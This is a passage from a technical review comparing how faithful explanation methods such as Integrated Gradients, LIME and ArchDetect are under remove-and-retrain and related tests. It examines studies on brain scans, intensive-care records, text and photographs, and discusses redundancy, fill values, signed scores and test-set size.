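The kept values could also reveal the first model's prediction. Rahman and colleagues computed each map for the class that the model predicted, so the pattern of zeros may differ between people it labelled as patients and people it labelled as controls. An SVM could pick up that difference through the correlations. It is harder to judge whether this happened because Rahman and colleagues say in one place that the ranking uses the size of the scores and in another that it uses signed scores.

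Even without these problems, the study couldn't be used to choose between methods, because it tested only Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of it. The study provides weak support for the autism benchmark.

### Decoding mental states without retraining

Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023), in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, compared nine methods on a different task. Their networks used a three-dimensional map of brain activity to identify what the person was doing or experiencing, such as moving a foot, looking at a face, or feeling heat on the arm. The three datasets covered 44, 44 and 58 people, and average accuracy on new people ranged from 77.8% to 96.2%.

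To test faithfulness, they set the highest-scoring points in each map to zero, without retraining the network, and counted how many they had to remove before its accuracy fell to chance. It took fewer removals with Integrated Gradients, DeepLift, DeepLift SHAP, gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation (which works backwards through the network, dividing the output among the units of each layer) than with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM.

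This agrees with the autism benchmark on Integrated Gradients and DeepLift, which is useful because this test involves no retraining. But the test's design favours these methods. For a linear model, setting an input to zero changes the output by exactly that input's gradient times input score. The plain gradient can rank a point highly even if its value is already close to zero and removing it barely changes the output.

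Keeping the signs of the scores also helps the winning methods. Thomas and colleagues took the absolute value of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad scores, while Integrated Gradients kept its signs. Suppose three points contribute +2, +1 and −2.5 to the evidence for the correct answer, for a total of +0.5. A signed ranking removes the +2 first, so the total falls to −1.5 and the network gets the answer wrong. Ranking by size removes the −2.5 first, and the total rises to +3. The second ranking looks worse, though it correctly puts the point with the largest effect first. Signed scores can therefore help a method in a test on the original network, though they can hurt it under ROAR.

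Thomas and colleagues also compared the attribution maps with what is known about the brain, using references that included a standard statistical analysis of the same scans and a map predicted from 13,459 neuroimaging publications. The more faithful methods matched these references less well. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM matched them best, followed by the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

They attribute this to redundancy. Neighbouring parts of the brain tend to be active together, so a network can recognise a mental state from a few points in a large active area. A faithful method highlights only those few points, whereas the statistical analysis tests every point separately and finds the whole area. For pictures of faces, for example, the analysis found activity in several regions outside the brain's main face area, and most of the faithful methods did not highlight these regions.

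Thomas and colleagues therefore recommend DeepLift SHAP, DeepLift or Integrated Gradients for understanding how a network decides, and Guided Backprop or the plain gradient for learning which parts of the brain are linked to a mental state. This is a problem for the autism study, which selected Integrated Gradients as the most reliable method and then used it to look for biomarkers. By their reasoning, a region missing from the study's list could be just as strongly linked to autism as one near the top. However, their advice is based on activity maps and convolutional networks, and may not apply to tables of correlations.

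### Repeatability across scans

Even a faithful attribution is of little use for an individual patient if it changes with every scan. In *How Reliable Is Individualized Functional-Network Attribution in Resting-State fMRI Cognitive Prediction*, Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) measured how much attributions change between scans, using data from 875 people in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running study of ageing and dementia. They trained a neural network to predict two cognitive test scores from functional connectivity. To explain a prediction, they grouped the brain into seven large networks, set all the connections of each one to zero in turn, and recorded how the prediction changed. This gave a ranking of the seven brain networks for each person.

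They compared these rankings in three ways. The table gives the average rank correlation for each of the two cognitive tests, the MMSE and the ADAS-Cog13.

| Comparison | MMSE | ADAS-Cog13 |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the same scan | 0.948 | 0.950 |
| Scans of the same person on different visits | 0.609 | 0.616 |
| Scans of different people | 0.463 | 0.472 |

The two halves of a single scan agree almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence that the ranking will be the same on another day. The correlation between two different people is already about 0.47, so most of the agreement between visits comes from a pattern that everyone shares, and only about 0.15 of it is specific to the person.

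Some of the change between visits may be real. The median gap was two years, and many of these people had memory problems that could have worsened. The model was a weak predictor, explaining about 5% of the variation in one score and 9% in the other, so it may have responded mainly to features common to the whole group. The seven rankings overlap, because removing either of two brain networks also removes the connection between them. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge all of this and note that the part specific to each person may be larger than they measured.

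An explainer can be repeatable without being faithful to the model. One that always returned the same ranking, regardless of the model, would score a perfect 1 on every comparison in the table, including the one between different people. ROAR does not measure repeatability, so a method can do well on it even if its attribution scores would be quite different if the same people were scanned again.

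Comparing preprocessing versions in the autism study is more like comparing two halves of one scan than comparing scans from separate visits. The study also scores single connections, which are harder to measure than large networks. Bhat and colleagues cite a review in which stable differences between people accounted for only about 29% of the variation in a single connection.

### What would make a region a biomarker?

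Vidya and colleagues argue that their regions are genuine markers of autism because other research links the same regions to autism. Their most specific support is a genetic study that found the largest abnormalities in the primary visual cortex, which lies along the calcarine sulcus. This study carries some weight because it used different data and methods. But they also cite work linking autism to the frontal cortex, temporal cortex, amygdala, cerebellum and two large brain networks, and with so many candidates, almost any list of regions would match some of the research.

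*Discovering robust biomarkers of psychiatric disorders from resting-state functional MRI* (Chan, Girish and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 65 studies that used graph neural networks to find markers of autism, ADHD, depression or schizophrenia. The reported features varied greatly between studies of the same disorder, and only a small set of regions recurred. Chan and colleagues describe checking results against the literature as subjective and inconsistent, and call for objective measures of robustness instead.

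To make a stronger case for the visual regions, a researcher would first choose the columns and train the network on data from some sites, then test it on people from other sites and check whether the same regions rank highest. Vidya and colleagues agree that their findings are preliminary until someone tests them on other data. Repeating the analysis on random subsets of the original 884 people would also help, because a region that drops off the list when a fifth of them are removed is a poor candidate.

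A high attribution score doesn't show whether a connection is stronger or weaker in autistic people, as Vidya and colleagues acknowledge, or whether it differs between the groups at all. The connection could be a suppressor variable that only helps the network cancel noise. The next step would be to compare the average strength of each connection in the two groups, which would answer both questions without an attribution method.

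Even if there is a difference, it may come from how people behave in the scanner rather than from autism. Thomas and colleagues mention the suggestion that models could tell patients from controls by their head movement. Excluding the worst scans reduces this risk, but the groups can still differ in smaller movements. A difference in the visual cortex could also arise because one group closed their eyes or dozed off more often. Matching the groups on movement and recording whether their eyes were open would help rule out these explanations.

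For diagnosis, the region would also have to separate autism from conditions that doctors might confuse it with, as well as from typical development, the only comparison this dataset allows. To call the region a marker for one particular patient, a researcher would need to show that the patient's attribution on a second visit resembles their first more closely than it resembles a stranger's.

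## What retraining tests show on clinical time series and text

An intensive care patient's record is a table with a row for each hour and a column for each measurement. Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, ran remove-and-retrain (ROAR) on 43,005 such records from a Boston hospital. Their networks used the first 24 hours of data to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. The 164 variables over 24 hours give each patient 3,936 cells, and each cell counts as a separate feature.

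Meng and colleagues ranked each patient's cells by the size of their attribution scores. They replaced the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of cells, giving each cell its variable's average in the training data, and retrained the network at each level. They compared 11 attribution methods with a random ranking but did not include LIME.

Four of the five networks take the grid as input: an LSTM, which processes the hours in order; a temporal convolutional network (TCN); a Transformer; and IMV-LSTM, which produces its own importance scores. The fifth, AutoInt, takes a flat table of 409 summary values, such as each variable's minimum and maximum. Gradient methods don't work on AutoInt's categorical inputs.

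The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure suited to rare outcomes such as death. A perfect model scores 1. The first row is for intact data. The other rows are averages over all removal levels, and for these, lower is better.

| Ranking | AutoInt | LSTM | TCN | Transformer | IMV-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact data) | 0.508 | 0.660 | 0.666 | 0.686 | 0.769 |
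| ArchDetect | 0.251 | 0.369 | 0.446 | 0.379 | 0.382 |
| Feature ablation | 0.279 | 0.438 | 0.479 | 0.425 | 0.408 |
| SmoothGrad | n/a | 0.551 | 0.581 | 0.578 | 0.475 |
| Integrated Gradients | n/a | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.588 | 0.465 |
| Gradient | n/a | 0.558 | 0.587 | 0.616 | 0.566 |
| Occlusion | 0.456 | 0.617 | 0.609 | 0.653 | 0.684 |
| Random | 0.401 | 0.615 | 0.605 | 0.662 | 0.669 |

ArchDetect came first on every network, with averages 26% to 43% below those of the random ranking. Feature ablation, which replaces one cell at a time and records the change in output, always came second. The gradient methods clearly beat the random ranking on three networks but only slightly on the TCN. Their order also depended on the network, even though the patients were the same. Integrated Gradients was the worst of the six on the LSTM and the best on IMV-LSTM.

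Occlusion did no better than random, which is odd because it works like feature ablation except that it replaces a block of neighbouring cells. On AutoInt, occlusion and two other perturbation methods scored almost the same (0.454 to 0.456), and all three did worse than random. A shared setting or a software error could explain this better than three separate failures. Meng and colleagues don't discuss it.

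ArchDetect's lead also needs a closer look. It starts from a grid of zeros, inserts one cell's real value, and measures how much the output changes relative to that value. The score is

sᵢ = [ (M(xᵢ alone) − M(0)) / xᵢ ]²

where M is the network's output. The patient's other cells don't appear in this formula. Two patients with the same reading in the same hour therefore get the same score for it, however different their conditions are. If the output changes roughly in proportion to the inserted value, the score is the same for everyone, and ArchDetect in effect gives a fixed ranking. Removing the same cells from every patient may well destroy more information than removing different cells from each. A simple check would be to apply ArchDetect's average ranking to all patients. If the result were just as good, its success would say little about how well it explains individual predictions.

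### Why neighbouring hours are redundant

A patient's heart rate at 3 o'clock usually predicts the rate at 4 o'clock well. Meng and colleagues also introduced exact copies when they prepared the data. They averaged the measurements within each hour and filled empty hours with the nearest earlier or later value, so a blood test taken once fills all 24 hourly cells with the same number. Another 42 variables, such as demographic details and long-term illnesses, don't change from hour to hour and make up about a quarter of the grid.

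Removing cells at random therefore does very little damage. With 90% of the cells gone, a variable still has 2.4 of its 24 cells on average, and the chance that it has lost all of them is only about 8%.

The results fit this. The Transformer's area under the ROC curve was 0.939 on intact data. If it had stayed at 0.939 until 90% of the cells were removed, then fallen in a straight line to 0.5, its average would have been 0.917. The actual average under random removal was 0.918, so the retrained Transformer's area under the curve apparently barely fell until the last step.

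Any ranking that groups a variable's hours together can easily beat this control, just as removing a rectangle from a photograph does more damage than removing scattered pixels. A stronger control would remove whole variables at random. ArchDetect might still beat that control by a wide margin, but its lead over the current one doesn't show that it would.

Meng and colleagues offer two further arguments for ArchDetect. First, when it was applied to different networks, any two networks shared at least 40 of their top 50 variables. They consider such agreement necessary because the true set of important features is unique. The data may have only one such set, but equally accurate networks can rely on different variables, as the lender's two networks do.

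Second, ArchDetect's top variables included 26 of the 37 that doctors use in standard severity scores. It picked 65 variables across the five networks, and a random choice of 65 would include about 15 of the 37. This is good evidence that the rankings are medically plausible, but not that they are faithful.

### The same hospital's records without retraining

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, also used MIMIC-IV but tested the original networks without retraining them. They ran three networks on each of three tasks (predicting death, length of stay and a complication of diabetes). They scored explainers by comprehensiveness multiplied by one minus sufficiency, so an explainer scores high only if its top-ranked features matter and the rest do not.

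Integrated Gradients beat the random ranking in all nine combinations. The Chefer method, which weights a network's attention by its gradients, applied to six of them and beat Integrated Gradients in four. LIME did worse than the random ranking in three of the nine. Fan and colleagues gave it only 200 altered copies per patient, which may be too few for records with so many features. Using more copies would take even longer, and they already estimate that explaining all 137,778 patients in the mortality task would take 64 hours with LIME and 300 with SHAP.

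Retraining may hide differences between methods that show up in tests without it. In *PyHealth 2.0* (2026), which describes the software that Fan and colleagues used, removing the top-ranked features lowered the confidence of a Transformer that predicts mortality by 0.60 with Integrated Gradients and 0.32 with DeepLIFT. In the ROAR results of Meng and colleagues, the two methods scored almost the same on a Transformer (0.588 and 0.594). A retrained network can replace a missing cell with the next hour's value, which would shrink the gap between a good ranking and a mediocre one. This is only one possible reason, because the studies also prepared their data differently. Neither of the studies without retraining included ArchDetect, so nobody has checked its first place without retraining.

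Redundancy over time also causes problems for doctors who read the explanations. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) compares attribution maps for moments five minutes apart in two patients with circulatory failure. The maps changed sharply, although the patients' condition had presumably changed little. Both of a patient's maps could be faithful if the network switched between readings that contain the same information, but a doctor would struggle to use either.

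### Recomputing the scores after each round

Text has the same redundancy, since a reviewer who likes a film usually gives several signs of it. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to deal with this. Hooker and colleagues had suggested recomputing attributions after each round for models that ignore some features. Recursive ROAR does so for every model:

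1. Train a model on the original texts and compute attributions for every training and test example.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of each text's tokens with a mask symbol.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and measure its performance on the masked test set.
4. Compute new attributions, this time for the new model.
5. Mask another 10% according to the new attributions, keep the earlier masks, and repeat from step 3 until nothing is left.

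Madsen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a short review. Suppose the first model relies on "great" and ignores "liked", which carries the same information.

| Words masked | ROAR | Recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|
| None | The movie is great. I really liked it. | The movie is great. I really liked it. |
| One | The movie is ___. I really liked it. | The movie is ___. I really liked it. |
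| Two | The ___ is ___. I really liked it. | The movie is ___. I really ___ it. |

After masking "great", ROAR keeps using the first model's ranking, which places "liked" low, so it masks "movie" next. The retrained model can still use "liked" to classify the review as positive, so a faithful explainer gets no credit. Recursive ROAR instead ranks the words again using the retrained model, which has to rely on "liked" because "great" is gone. A faithful explainer then ranks "liked" first, and masking it removes the remaining sentiment.

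Recomputing has a similar effect on the table in which x₁ and x₂ both equal the label and the model uses only x₁. The faithful explainer now removes x₁ and then x₂, so accuracy falls to 50% after two removals instead of averaging 75%. An explainer that wrongly splits the credit between x₁ and x₂ gets the same result, as does one that starts with the unused x₂. Recursive ROAR therefore no longer penalises the faithful explainer, but it still does not distinguish it from the other two.

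Recomputing the scores made a clear difference on real data. In one dataset, used to detect diabetes from hospital records averaging more than 2,200 tokens, Madsen and colleagues found that the plain gradient beat random masking only when they recomputed the scores.

### Results by task and model

Madsen and colleagues used eight datasets. Diabetes and Anemia come from MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the hospital data. SST and IMDB contain film reviews. In SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The three bAbI tasks are artificial stories with questions.

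They tested an LSTM that reads the text in both directions and combines what it reads using attention weights, and RoBERTa, a Transformer pretrained on a large amount of text. They trained each model five times from different random seeds. The attribution methods they compared were the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and, for the LSTM only, the attention weights.

Their summary score compares an explainer's curve with the random one:

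RACU = ∫ [b(r) − p(r)] dr / ∫ [b(r) − b(1)] dr

Here p(r) is performance after masking a share r of the tokens in the explainer's order, b(r) is performance after masking the same share at random, and b(1) is performance with everything masked. An explainer scores 0% if it does no better than random, and 100% if performance drops immediately to the fully masked level. The table leaves out gradient times input.

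| Dataset | LSTM, attention | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa, gradient | RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 48.2 |
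| bAbI-2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the task and the model, and that no method deserves a general recommendation. The table supports this conclusion, since on SNLI Integrated Gradients does worse than random with the LSTM but better than every other method with RoBERTa. With both models, though, it beats the gradient on film reviews and loses to it on Diabetes and the bAbI stories. Integrated Gradients also takes about 50 times as much computation as the gradient, which Madsen and colleagues think is rarely worthwhile.

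The two clinical datasets are a poor basis for comparing the models. RoBERTa can take at most 512 tokens, less than a quarter of an average record, so the two models weren't using the same evidence. Some scores are also very uncertain. For example, the 95% interval for RoBERTa's gradient score on Anemia runs from about 4 to 30.

The size of each step matters too. If "great" and "liked" both fall within the same 10%, the test masks them together, but if the first 10% contains only one of several copies, the rest of that step is wasted on other words. Madsen and colleagues therefore also masked one token at a time, up to ten tokens. For RoBERTa on Diabetes with Integrated Gradients, masking ten tokens this way lowered performance to 55%, while masking about 51 at once lowered it only to 65%.

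They say that their conclusions hold after this change, and faithfulness does still vary by task, but some of the individual rankings change. For the LSTM on IMDB, Integrated Gradients has the best score with 10% steps but the worst over the first ten single tokens. On bAbI, it ranks higher in the ten-token test than with 10% steps. Ten tokens are only a small part of a long review, so both IMDB results could be right, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether to use Integrated Gradients on IMDB.

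Masks can still reveal the label under Recursive ROAR, though recomputing the attributions after each retraining limits this. If the test masks "and" only in positive reviews and the next model learns that pattern, a faithful attribution method will highlight "and" in negative reviews. The test will then mask it there too. On bAbI-3, RoBERTa's performance still rose slightly at 60% masking.

### Which model does the score describe?

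Recursive ROAR explains a different model in every round. The original model's attributions determine only the first 10% of tokens to be masked. The tokens that bring the total from 40% to 50% are chosen using the fifth model, which was trained on texts with 40% of their tokens already masked. An explainer that works well on the original model could score lower because it fails on these later models, or higher because they are easier to explain.

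Madsen and colleagues regard their test as a test of the architecture, and accept that it can't judge the explanation of one particular trained model. Their confidence intervals indicate how much the result might vary between trained models. The test is useful for a team choosing an explainer before training a model of a known type, but a hospital that wants to audit the predictions of a model it already has needs a different method.

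### Training one model to accept gaps

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024, first released in 2023) avoid retraining by fine-tuning the model to handle texts with any share of their tokens masked. When they fine-tune RoBERTa for a task, they leave half of each batch of texts intact. For each text in the other half, they mask a randomly chosen share of the tokens, between 0% and 100%. They can then mask the test texts in 10% steps and recompute the attributions at each step, as in Recursive ROAR, but with the same model throughout.

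EVAL-X masks columns at a fixed rate of one half, so it almost never leaves just one column of a 14-column table visible. Drawing the rate uniformly between 0% and 100% avoids this weakness, because one masked row in 15 then keeps exactly one column.

Across 16 datasets, this training didn't reduce performance on intact text, though it took about twice as many passes through the data. With everything masked, ordinary fine-tuned models often did worse than always guessing the most common class, while the specially trained models did at least as well as that baseline. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar compared the model's internal activations on masked test texts with those on randomly masked validation texts. They found almost no sign of distribution shift, except on a few datasets with every token masked. They acknowledge that the test can miss a real shift, but most earlier work didn't check for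 one.

On Diabetes and the three bAbI tasks, the gradient led Integrated Gradients by 16 to 62 points with RoBERTa under Recursive ROAR. In the new test, which used the specially trained model, the two methods were within 4 points of each other on all four, ignoring the signs of the scores. On bAbI-3, Integrated Gradients rose from −27.9% to 100.9%. Retraining or leaking masks probably caused its earlier failure there, although the special training may also have made the model easier to explain.

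Madsen, Reddy and Chandar report that methods based on masking are consistently the most faithful. The simplest is leave-one-out, which masks each token in turn and records the change in output. The most thorough is a beam search, which tries many masking orders and keeps those that hurt the model most. Two things weaken this finding:

- Beam search looks for the order that gets the best mark on the test, so its high scores are almost guaranteed. It is also too slow for long texts, including both clinical datasets.
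- Leave-one-out owes much of its lead to signed scores. As in the brain-activity tests, a signed ranking can push the model towards the wrong answer. This takes performance below the fully masked level and produces scores above 100%. On Anemia, leave-one-out gets 165% with signs but only 49% without them, compared with 62% for the gradient.

Leave-one-out also underrates redundant words. If a model classifies a review as positive whenever it contains "great" or "liked", and a review contains both, masking either word alone doesn't change the prediction, so both words score zero.

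The main limitation of this approach is that it applies only to models trained this way. A hospital with an existing model would have to fine-tune it again, and the explanations would then apply to the new version rather than the original. The method also relies on RoBERTa's earlier training with masked text. Models that generate text one word at a time usually lack this training, and Madsen, Reddy and Chandar leave them to future work.

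For intensive care data, a researcher could train a network in the same way on grids with random gaps. She would need to mask whole variables as well as scattered cells, because the network could nearly always fill in scattered cells from the neighbouring hours. Masking whole variables would teach it what to do when a blood test is missing for the entire day.

### From classifiers to language models

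Retraining tests are hard to run on large language models. Even in 2021, Madsen and colleagues thought T5, Google's text-generating model, would be difficult to fine-tune as many times as the tests require. Training on masked text is more practical because it is done only once.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, whose authors include Andreas Madsen, the AI company Guide Labs applied this idea to Steerling-8B, a text generator with 8 billion parameters. The model learns to fill in masked words from the start of its training, so a masked word in the user's text is a familiar input. A word's attribution score is the change in the output when a mask replaces that word. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

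This extends the approach beyond classification, but the model still needs special training, so the approach can't be used to test explanations of language models already in use. The score is also leave-one-out, so for the review with "great" and "liked", it could accurately measure the effect of removing either word alone and still give both almost no credit.

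## Why rankings differ between data types

In 2019, Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking when tested on photographs with remove-and-retrain (ROAR). It ranked first on brain connectivity data in 2025, and in 2026 it ranked first on one tabular dataset and fourth on another. Vidya and colleagues contrast their brain results with the photograph study and conclude that the best method depends on both the type of data and the model's architecture. This may be true, but the two studies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish it.

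Part of the conflict comes from comparing different kinds of result. "No better than random" compares Integrated Gradients with a control, while "first" and "fourth" are ranks among the methods each study tested. The photograph and brain studies share only two methods, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which performed best on photographs, were not tested in the brain study or in *AGOP-IxG*, the source of the two tabular results, so Integrated Gradients might have ranked below them there too.

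### The main studies side by side

The table covers studies that replace removed features with a number. It leaves out graphs and text because a removed edge or word has no average value to replace it.

| Study | Data and number of features | Fill value | Ranking | Order of removal | Retrained model | Random control | Best under ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooker and colleagues | Photographs, about 50,000 pixels | Average colour | Per-sample | Signed score | ResNet-50 | Yes | SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad |
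| Cai and colleagues | Small images, 784 to 9,216 pixels | Same as baseline | Per-sample | Signed score | Three convolutional networks | Yes | None beat random |
| Vidya and colleagues | Brain scans, 1,000 connections | Zero | Not reported | Not reported | Autoencoder with classifier | Yes | Integrated Gradients |
| *AGOP-IxG* | Adult Income, 104 columns | Training mean | Fixed | Size of score | Fully connected network | No | Integrated Gradients |
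| *AGOP-IxG* | Credit Default, 23 columns | Training mean | Fixed | Size of score | Fully connected network | No | LIME |
| Liu and colleagues | Synthetic tables, 5 to 12 columns | Expected value given the other columns | Per-sample | Signed score | Fully connected network or decision tree | Yes | SHAPR or MAPLE |
| Meng and colleagues | Hospital records, 3,936 cells | Training mean | Per-sample | Size of score | Four sequence networks | Yes | ArchDetect |

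No two studies in the table have the same design.

### Redundancy

When features are redundant, removing the top-ranked ones lowers accuracy less, whichever ranking is used. Hooker and colleagues used the same network design, methods and fill rule on three photograph datasets, which allows a partial check. The table shows accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels.

| Dataset | Intact images | Random ranking | Integrated Gradients | Difference |
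|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.68% | 63.53% | 68.20% | 4.7 points |
| Food 101 | 84.54% | 68.37% | 80.87% | 12.5 points |
| Birdsnap | 66.65% | 38.12% | 60.30% | 22.2 points |

Integrated Gradients falls furthest behind the random ranking on Birdsnap, where random removal lowers accuracy the most. This suggests that redundancy limits how far any ranking can differ from random. Redundancy doesn't explain why Integrated Gradients does worse than random instead of better. It may also not be the only cause of the differences between datasets, because they vary in size from 47,386 training images for Birdsnap to 1.28 million for ImageNet.

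Liu and colleagues varied redundancy by changing the correlation between columns in their synthetic tables. Their test does not retrain the model. It replaces one column at a time with the value expected from the others and checks whether the change in the model's output matches the explainer's attributions. On linear data with independent columns, most explainers scored above 0.9 out of 1. As the correlation rose, their scores generally fell, and LIME's fell by as much as 90% at a correlation of 0.99. MAPLE's scores stayed fairly stable on two of the datasets, so redundancy can change how the methods rank as well as how they score.

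However, the test is harder to interpret when columns are highly correlated. For a linear model, many explainers score a column by how far its value is from the column's average, but the test depends on how far that value is from what the other columns predict. With five columns and a correlation of 0.99 between each pair, these two distances have a correlation of only 0.11, so an explainer could describe the model correctly and still do badly on the test.

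On graphs, the redundant information may be in features that the test never removes. Amara and colleagues suggest this is why neural networks stayed accurate on some real datasets after most of the edges were removed from the graphs.

### Fill values and baselines

Hooker and colleagues used a black image as the baseline for Integrated Gradients but filled removed pixels with the average colour. This mismatch might explain the method's poor result on photographs.

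Other studies suggest that matching the fill value to the baseline may help Integrated Gradients, but is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result. Cai and colleagues matched the two, and Integrated Gradients still did no better than random under ROAR on any of their three image datasets. Meng and colleagues used a baseline of random numbers between 0 and 1 and filled removed cells with training means. Despite this mismatch, Integrated Gradients clearly beat the random ranking on some of their networks. *AGOP-IxG* used the training mean for both the baseline and the fill value, and Integrated Gradients came first on one dataset and fourth on the other.

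A fill value with a natural meaning might still make a difference. A correlation of zero means that two brain regions are unrelated, whereas a black pixel may be part of a black bird. But a correlation of zero can also be informative. If two regions are strongly connected in most people but unconnected in many autistic people, the missing connection is evidence for autism. Yet Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives it a score of zero, just as it gives a black pixel a score of zero when the baseline is black.

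The fill value sometimes has to change with the data type. *TIB* (2026), which proposes an explainer for models that match pictures with captions, describes a single ROAR procedure for both pictures and captions. The procedure removes the top 25% of features, then replaces removed pixels with the average colour and removed words with a blank token. Words have no average, so a study that covers both types can use the same rule for choosing a fill value but not the same value.

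The removal rule can also change the size of an effect without changing the conclusions, as Amara and colleagues found when they compared deleting edges with setting their weights to zero. Di Mauro and colleagues compared GNNExplainer with SubgraphX, without retraining, by deleting the same number of edges for both. Deleting the edges GNNExplainer selected changed the prediction more often in seven of nine combinations of dataset and network, and the other two were inconclusive, so the ranking did not clearly reverse between datasets when the removal rule stayed the same.

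### Signed scores and fixed rankings

The best evidence about Integrated Gradients on photographs comes from a supplementary experiment by Hooker and colleagues. They squared the scores from the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop before ranking the pixels, which gives the same order as ranking by absolute value. All three methods went from worse than random to slightly better than random. With 90% of the pixels removed, squaring improved Guided Backprop's result by 8.43%.

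The sign alone therefore determined whether these methods did better or worse than random. If the main experiment had ranked pixels by the size of their attributions, ignoring sign, as the hospital study did with its cells, Integrated Gradients would have done "slightly better than random", and the contrast with the brain study would have been much weaker. Squaring explains only a small part of the lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, and Hooker and colleagues leave the reason for that lead as an open question.

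The effect of using a fixed ranking is harder to judge. Funke et al. and Katakam both describe ROAR as a test of global importance, which is true of their versions but not of the original.

The choice between fixed and per-sample rankings also tends to follow the data type. A fixed ranking makes sense for tabular data, where a column means the same thing in every row, but makes little sense for photographs, where the same pixel may show a wing in one picture and sky in the next. An apparent difference between tabular data and photographs could therefore be due to the type of ranking. None of the studies in the table ran both versions, although Hameed and colleagues found in their tests without retraining that fixed rankings made the results much more alike.

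### Model architecture

Meng and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that architecture matters, because they used the same patients, fill values and random control for several networks. The table shows how far Integrated Gradients scored below the random ranking by area under the precision-recall curve. It also shows where Integrated Gradients ranked among the six gradient methods, by that measure and then by area under the ROC curve.

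| Network | Reduction compared with random | Place by precision-recall | Place by ROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5% | 6th | 5th |
| TCN | 2% | 4th | Joint 4th |
| Transformer | 11% | 2nd | 2nd |
| IMV-LSTM | 30% | 1st | 3rd |

By the first measure, Integrated Gradients moves from last to first for the same patients, as large a change as the one between photographs and brain scans. On IMV-LSTM, changing only the accuracy measure moves it from first to third.

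Some of these rankings may be due to chance. The test set has about 8,600 patients, and only about 7% of patients die in hospital, so the scores depend heavily on roughly 600 deaths. The published figures have no error bars, and the gap between fourth and sixth place on the LSTM is only 0.017. The difference between 5% and 30% is more convincing.

The experiment also can't separate the effects of the explained network and the retrained one, because both change together. Rezaei and colleagues showed on graphs that changing only the retrained network can affect the result. Liu and colleagues ran tests without retraining, where only the explained model matters. MAPLE did much worse on a decision tree than on a neural network or linear regression, while SHAP, SHAPR and LIME changed little. Some explainers therefore seem more sensitive than others to the type of model.

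### The sampling budget of LIME and SHAP

LIME may have done poorly on the brain data because it had too few altered copies of each input, and its results on the two tabular datasets fit this explanation. *AGOP-IxG* gave LIME about 43 copies per column on Credit, where it ranked first, and about 10 on Adult, where it ranked third. The same total would provide only one copy per column on the brain data. But the number of copies used in the brain study is unknown, and three datasets that differ in so many other ways are weak evidence.

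Shapley values have a similar problem. Meng and colleagues estimated them by adding a patient's cells in random order and recording each change in the output. With 3,936 cells, one random order takes about 3,900 runs of the network per patient, or roughly 169 million for the whole dataset. On the four networks that take hourly data, this method scored within 0.013 of the random ranking. GradientShap, which approximates Shapley values from gradients, did far better on IMV-LSTM, scoring 0.470 compared with 0.668 for the sampling method and 0.669 for the random ranking. The sampling method may have used too few random orders, though a software error could also explain its result.

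Integrated Gradients needs a much smaller budget: 25 steps along the path on photographs and 50 on tables.

### Test-set size

Small test sets can reorder methods by chance. If a model classifies a share p of n test examples correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

The table applies this formula to accuracies typical of each dataset.

| Test set | Examples | Accuracy | Standard error |
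|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 68.2% | 0.2 points |
| Adult | 9,045 | 81.5% | 0.4 points |
| Credit | 6,000 | 77.4% | 0.5 points |
| Birdsnap | 2,443 | 60.3% | 1.0 point |
| Autism data, all five folds | 884 | 80% | 1.3 points |
| Autism data, one fold | about 177 | 80% | 3.0 points |

Retraining several times averages out luck in training, but not luck in which examples ended up in the test set.

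Comparisons between methods are somewhat more precise than these figures suggest, because the retrained models are tested on the same examples. Both models will probably misclassify a hard scan, which lowers both accuracies but doesn't change the difference between them. Only examples that exactly one model gets right affect the difference. If these make up a share d of the n test examples, and the two accuracies are similar, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n).

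Suppose two models are each 80% accurate on one fold of the autism data. If their errors were independent, their predictions would differ for 32% of the people, and the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be 4.3 percentage points. If their predictions differed for only 10%, the standard error would be 2.4 points. With the same 10% over all 884 people, it would be 1.1 points, although this is slightly too low because the five folds share training data.

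By this standard, the result on ImageNet photographs isn't due to chance. The 4.7-point gap between Integrated Gradients and the random ranking is more than 15 standard errors, even without counting the precision gained by testing both on the same examples. In the brain study, a gap between two methods would need to exceed about 2 points at a given removal level to be convincing, so the order of the leading methods could easily change with another sample of people.

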